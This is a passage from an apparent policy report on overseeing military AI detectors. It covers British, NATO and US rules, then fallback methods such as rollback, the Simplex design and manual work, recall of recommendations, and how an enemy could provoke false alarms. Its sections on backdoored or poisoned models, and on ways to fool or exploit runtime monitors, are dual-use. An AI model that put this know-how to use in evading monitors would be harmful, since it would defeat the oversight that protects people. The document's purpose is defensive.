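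Britain relies more on making named people responsible than on approving a network. Its main policy for military AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, was published in November 2024 and covers a system's whole life. It requires each major part of the defence ministry to have a senior officer responsible for AI. Teams must assess a project's ethical risk, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. For computer security in general, the ministry began in 2023 to replace formal accreditation, a dated approval much like the old ATO, with Secure by Design. The person who owns a project is now also responsible for its security risk for as long as the system is in use.

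This avoids leaving a certificate in force after the system it describes has changed. It also means that the person who accepts the risk wants the project to succeed, whereas Chiulli's job was to judge a platform that others were building. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, note that the new British government has recently strengthened its commitment to its AI ambitions, which may increase the pressure on owners who accept the risk.

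NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. The most relevant to an alarm is governability, which requires that people be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles do not specify what evidence should trigger such action or how fast it must happen. NATO accredits its own networks, but each member approves its own sensors and models. A NATO headquarters that receives detections from the valley would therefore depend on a national authorisation, and would need an agreement with that nation to learn that it had lapsed.

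### The cost of waiting

American officials increasingly treat slow approval as a danger in itself. At the end of the July exercise, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said that the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough", according to U.S. Army Public Affairs. He argues that the side that finds and strikes targets faster wins, so a force that waits for a perfect system fights with a worse one in the meantime. Congress has also acted to reduce delays. Section 1521 of the fiscal 2026 act sets mandatory time limits for officials who authorise cloud-hosted systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Under Section 1513, the Pentagon must weigh how much any new security rule would slow development against the rule's benefit.

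Whether a force should delay a new system for more testing depends partly on how well it can monitor the system in service. Suppose a new detector would find 200 trucks a month that the old one misses, and another month of testing has a 5% chance of revealing a serious fault. If the fault would otherwise stay in service long enough to hide 6,000 trucks, testing prevents an average of 300 missed trucks, more than the 200 missed by keeping the old detector for another month, so it is better to wait. If monitoring and rollback would end the fault after it had hidden 600 trucks, testing prevents an average of only 30 missed trucks, and it is better to field the detector now.

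The calculation favours fast fielding only for faults that the monitor can detect. A backdoor that appears during a single crossing may give no warning, so a month of inspection before fielding is one of the few chances to find it. Counting missed trucks is also a poor way to measure harms such as the strike on the school at Minab, which a later correction cannot undo. A force can reasonably field a map display quickly but wait before letting the same software propose targets.

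### Choosing a response

After an alarm, staff must decide how to respond before they know the cause. Each main response suits a different kind of evidence and carries its own risk.

| Response | When it fits | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the node | One vehicle's software has changed | Losing that vehicle's view of the road |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Trouble began with an update | Restoring an old flaw |
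| Switch to a simpler system | The complex model is in doubt, and a simple one can do the essential work | Losing detail and speed |
| Continue with a warning | The evidence is weak | People approve recommendations anyway |
| Return to manual work | The whole pipeline is in doubt | Overloading staff who are out of practice |

A rough rule compares the harm from a compromised system with the cost of stopping it. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *C* the expected harm from continuing with a compromised system and *L* the cost of stopping, the force should stop when

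*pC* > *L*.

To justify acting on an alarm that is real 8.7% of the time, such as one from a single daily test in the valley, *C* has to be more than 11.5 times *L*. If the alarm requires two tests to agree and is real 77% of the time, 1.3 times is enough. Nobody will calculate these numbers accurately in the middle of a battle, so commanders should decide in advance how to respond to each type of alarm. They can also lower *L* by preparing a good fallback, which justifies acting on weaker evidence.

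Isolation can be partial. If 12 other vehicles send their reports through vehicle 17, disconnecting it entirely would block reports from all 13. The fusion node can instead ignore vehicle 17's own detections and keep accepting the reports it relays, since each has its own authentication tag. A compromised vehicle 17 could still delay or drop those reports, but it could not change them unnoticed.

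A warning barely disrupts operations, but that also makes it easy to ignore. Senior commanders in the war with Iran reportedly approved strikes despite warnings that some records were out of date. A warning is therefore more useful if it changes what the officer has to do, for example by requiring a second sensor to confirm each target until technicians have cleared the alarm.

### Rollback

To roll back, a vehicle replaces its current detector with an earlier approved one. The earlier file has to be on the vehicle already, because sending 100 megabytes over a 9.6-kilobit-per-second radio link would take about 23 hours. The vehicle also has to keep the old version's settings and canary answers, or it will fail its checks after the change.

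An enemy who knows of a flaw in an old version might provoke an alarm to cause a rollback to it. The vehicle should therefore roll back only to a version on a signed list of those that officials still approve, which may exclude the version it ran last week. If the list contains no older version, the force needs another kind of fallback.

Rollback also fixes only problems that the update introduced. If new paint on enemy trucks caused the alarm, an older detector will probably do no better, and if spoofed satellite navigation caused it, any detector will report the same wrong positions. If both versions were trained on the same poisoned data, both may have the same backdoor.

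### Simplex

Engineers who build flight controls have a well-developed method of switching to a simpler system. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* as Simplex. A complex controller runs the system while a simple, thoroughly verified one stands by. A small decision program lets the complex controller act only while the simple one could still recover the system. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

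Suppose a complex AI planner flies one of the valley's drones, and the simple controller can only fly it straight home. The drone covers one kilometre a minute and uses 1% of its battery a minute, and it should land with 10% left. Let *b* be the battery level in percent and *d* the distance home in kilometres. The decision program checks once a minute, and before the next check the planner could use another 1% and fly another kilometre away. The planner may therefore continue only if

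*b* ≥ *d* + 1 + 1 + 10.

At 20 kilometres, the simple controller takes over if the battery is below 32%. The program limits the damage whether the planner has a backdoor, has drifted or is merely wasteful. It does this without identifying the cause or needing an alarm from any of the statistical monitors.

The guarantee depends on the worst-case figures and on the measurements behind them. In a headwind that doubles the energy needed to get home, 32% is not enough. If spoofing makes a drone 20 kilometres away appear to be 5 kilometres from home, the program lets the planner continue down to 17%. The decision program and the simple controller therefore need inputs that the same attack cannot corrupt.

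Simplex is harder to apply to advice, because no formula defines when a summary becomes unsafe. An ordinary program can still check some claims in a summary. If the language model writes that six armoured vehicles are moving south, the program can count the southbound armoured vehicles on the fused list. If the counts differ, it can show the officer the list in a fixed layout instead of the summary. This check would catch a vehicle the model invented, but it would miss an error already in the list, or a summary that gets every number right and omits the bridging equipment.

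### Returning to manual work

At full scale, the detectors' work is too much to do by hand. The forty cameras take 2,400 pictures a minute, and an analyst who needs 30 seconds for each can examine only two in that time, so replacing the detectors would take 1,200 analysts. Ten analysts could look at one picture from each vehicle every two minutes, during which a truck moving at 15 metres a second travels 1.8 kilometres. A workable manual plan therefore has to list the roads that staff will stop watching.

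People also lose skills that they rarely use. *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, from the research organisation RAND, concludes that personnel must keep the ability to challenge machine outputs and to operate when systems degrade. At the July exercise, some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their new tablets, according to Axios. Those soldiers could have carried on without the tablets, but a unit that has used nothing else for five years may find it much harder unless it regularly practises with the system switched off.

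### Recalling recommendations

Stopping a compromised detector does not undo what people have already done with its results. Suppose headquarters learns at noon that the measurements on vehicle 17 were good until 09:14 and then changed. The lineage records list 60 recommendations from the 166 minutes between 09:14 and noon, and 18 of them used a detection from vehicle 17.

Staff can remove the vehicle's detections, run the fusion step again and keep any of the 18 recommendations that still have enough support. Suppose 14 do, because other vehicles saw the same trucks. Of the remaining four, two are awaiting approval and staff can cancel them, one has led to a drone launch and the crew can redirect the drone, and one has led to an artillery strike, which needs an investigation. It makes sense to deal first with the actions that somebody can still stop. At Maven's reported rate in the Iran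 campaign, even a six-hour gap between checks would cover about 85 targets, so software would have to prepare this list within minutes.

Everyone who received a withdrawn recommendation, including allies, should confirm receipt of the recall notice. The notice also needs a signature, because an enemy who could forge recalls could cancel true warnings without tampering with the detector.

The lineage records cover only recommendations that were made, so if the altered detector hid trucks, there would be no detections to trace. Technicians would have to run the approved detector on the 9,960 stored pictures from that morning. At ten pictures a second, the vehicle could process them in about 17 minutes. The result would show which trucks the officer should have known about, unless the intruder had also altered the pictures.

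### Alarms that an enemy provokes

If a force switches off its AI whenever an alarm sounds, an enemy can disable the AI by triggering alarms. Suppose all forty detectors shut down if five vehicles raise alarms within an hour. An enemy could light smoky fires in front of five cameras just before crossing the river. Smoke changes both the brightness of the pictures and the detector's confidence scores, so requiring two tests to agree would not help. The attack needs no access to the network, and the enemy can time it for when a shutdown would do the most harm.

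Some alarms are much easier to provoke than others. Anyone near the road can change what a camera sees, anyone with a jammer can make a vehicle miss a report, and anyone with a transmitter can send junk messages in vehicle 17's name. Changing the hash of the detector in memory normally requires an attack on the vehicle's computer. If the fusion node isolated vehicle 17 after ten messages with invalid tags, the enemy could silence it by sending ten such messages, just as anyone can lock a user out of a website that blocks accounts after several wrong passwords. The node should instead discard messages with invalid tags, count them and keep accepting valid ones.

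The automatic response should therefore be more severe when the alarm is harder to provoke from outside. The system could isolate a vehicle at once if a hash is wrong. If pictures darken and confidence falls, it could request a second sensor's view and leave the detector running. This gives a real intruder more time if the attack has the same effects as smoke.

Clearing alarms quickly also reduces what an enemy gains by provoking them. If an enemy provokes three alarms a day on each of eight vehicles, and each alarm takes a vehicle out of use for three hours, the fleet loses 72 of its 960 vehicle-hours a day, or 7.5%. A vehicle that can check its hash and run 299 stored canaries at ten a second needs about 30 seconds for the tests. If the whole procedure takes 15 minutes, the loss falls to 0.6%.

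An enemy might be able to get the detector withdrawn without setting off an alarm. If he announced that he had put a backdoor in it, officials who could not rule this out might stop using it. Comparing it with a second supplier's detector would give them some evidence for keeping it in use.

### Attribution and escalation

Even a real alarm rarely reveals who caused it, because an intruder may have used a stolen signing key. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (29 September 2026), a RAND Europe study for the British foreign ministry, examines how this uncertainty could affect relations between states.

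RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* warns that AI models fail often enough on their own to make an attack hard to distinguish from a malfunction. A state might retaliate for a malfunction or blame the wrong attacker. Non-state groups with access to the same techniques make attribution harder. A force can also lose credibility with allies and adversaries if they believe its AI is vulnerable, so even an enemy's unproven claim of a backdoor could do damage.

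The most serious danger the study identifies comes from systems shared by conventional and nuclear forces. If the same satellites or communication links serve both, an attack meant to blind a conventional AI system could accidentally reach nuclear command and control. The state under attack might then believe someone was preparing a nuclear strike.

RAND Europe based these findings on five scenarios, which can show how a crisis might develop but not how likely it is. In an earlier RAND report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) were more sceptical about attacks that hide objects from the Pentagon's AI systems. They found many of them impractical because such attacks require too much knowledge of the target system and are hard to carry out. That finding does not cover poisoned data or stolen signing keys,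 and the models have changed greatly since 2022, but it is still a reason to look for a fault before assuming an attack.

RAND recommends that governments share information about incidents with allies, agree on red lines and ways to communicate with adversaries, and prepare recovery plans. It also recommends a review after every significant incident to establish the cause. Such a review needs the altered files, and restoring the approved detector on vehicle 17 would erase them. Technicians should therefore copy the altered detector, the contents of memory and the logs before they repair the vehicle, even though this keeps it out of action a little longer.
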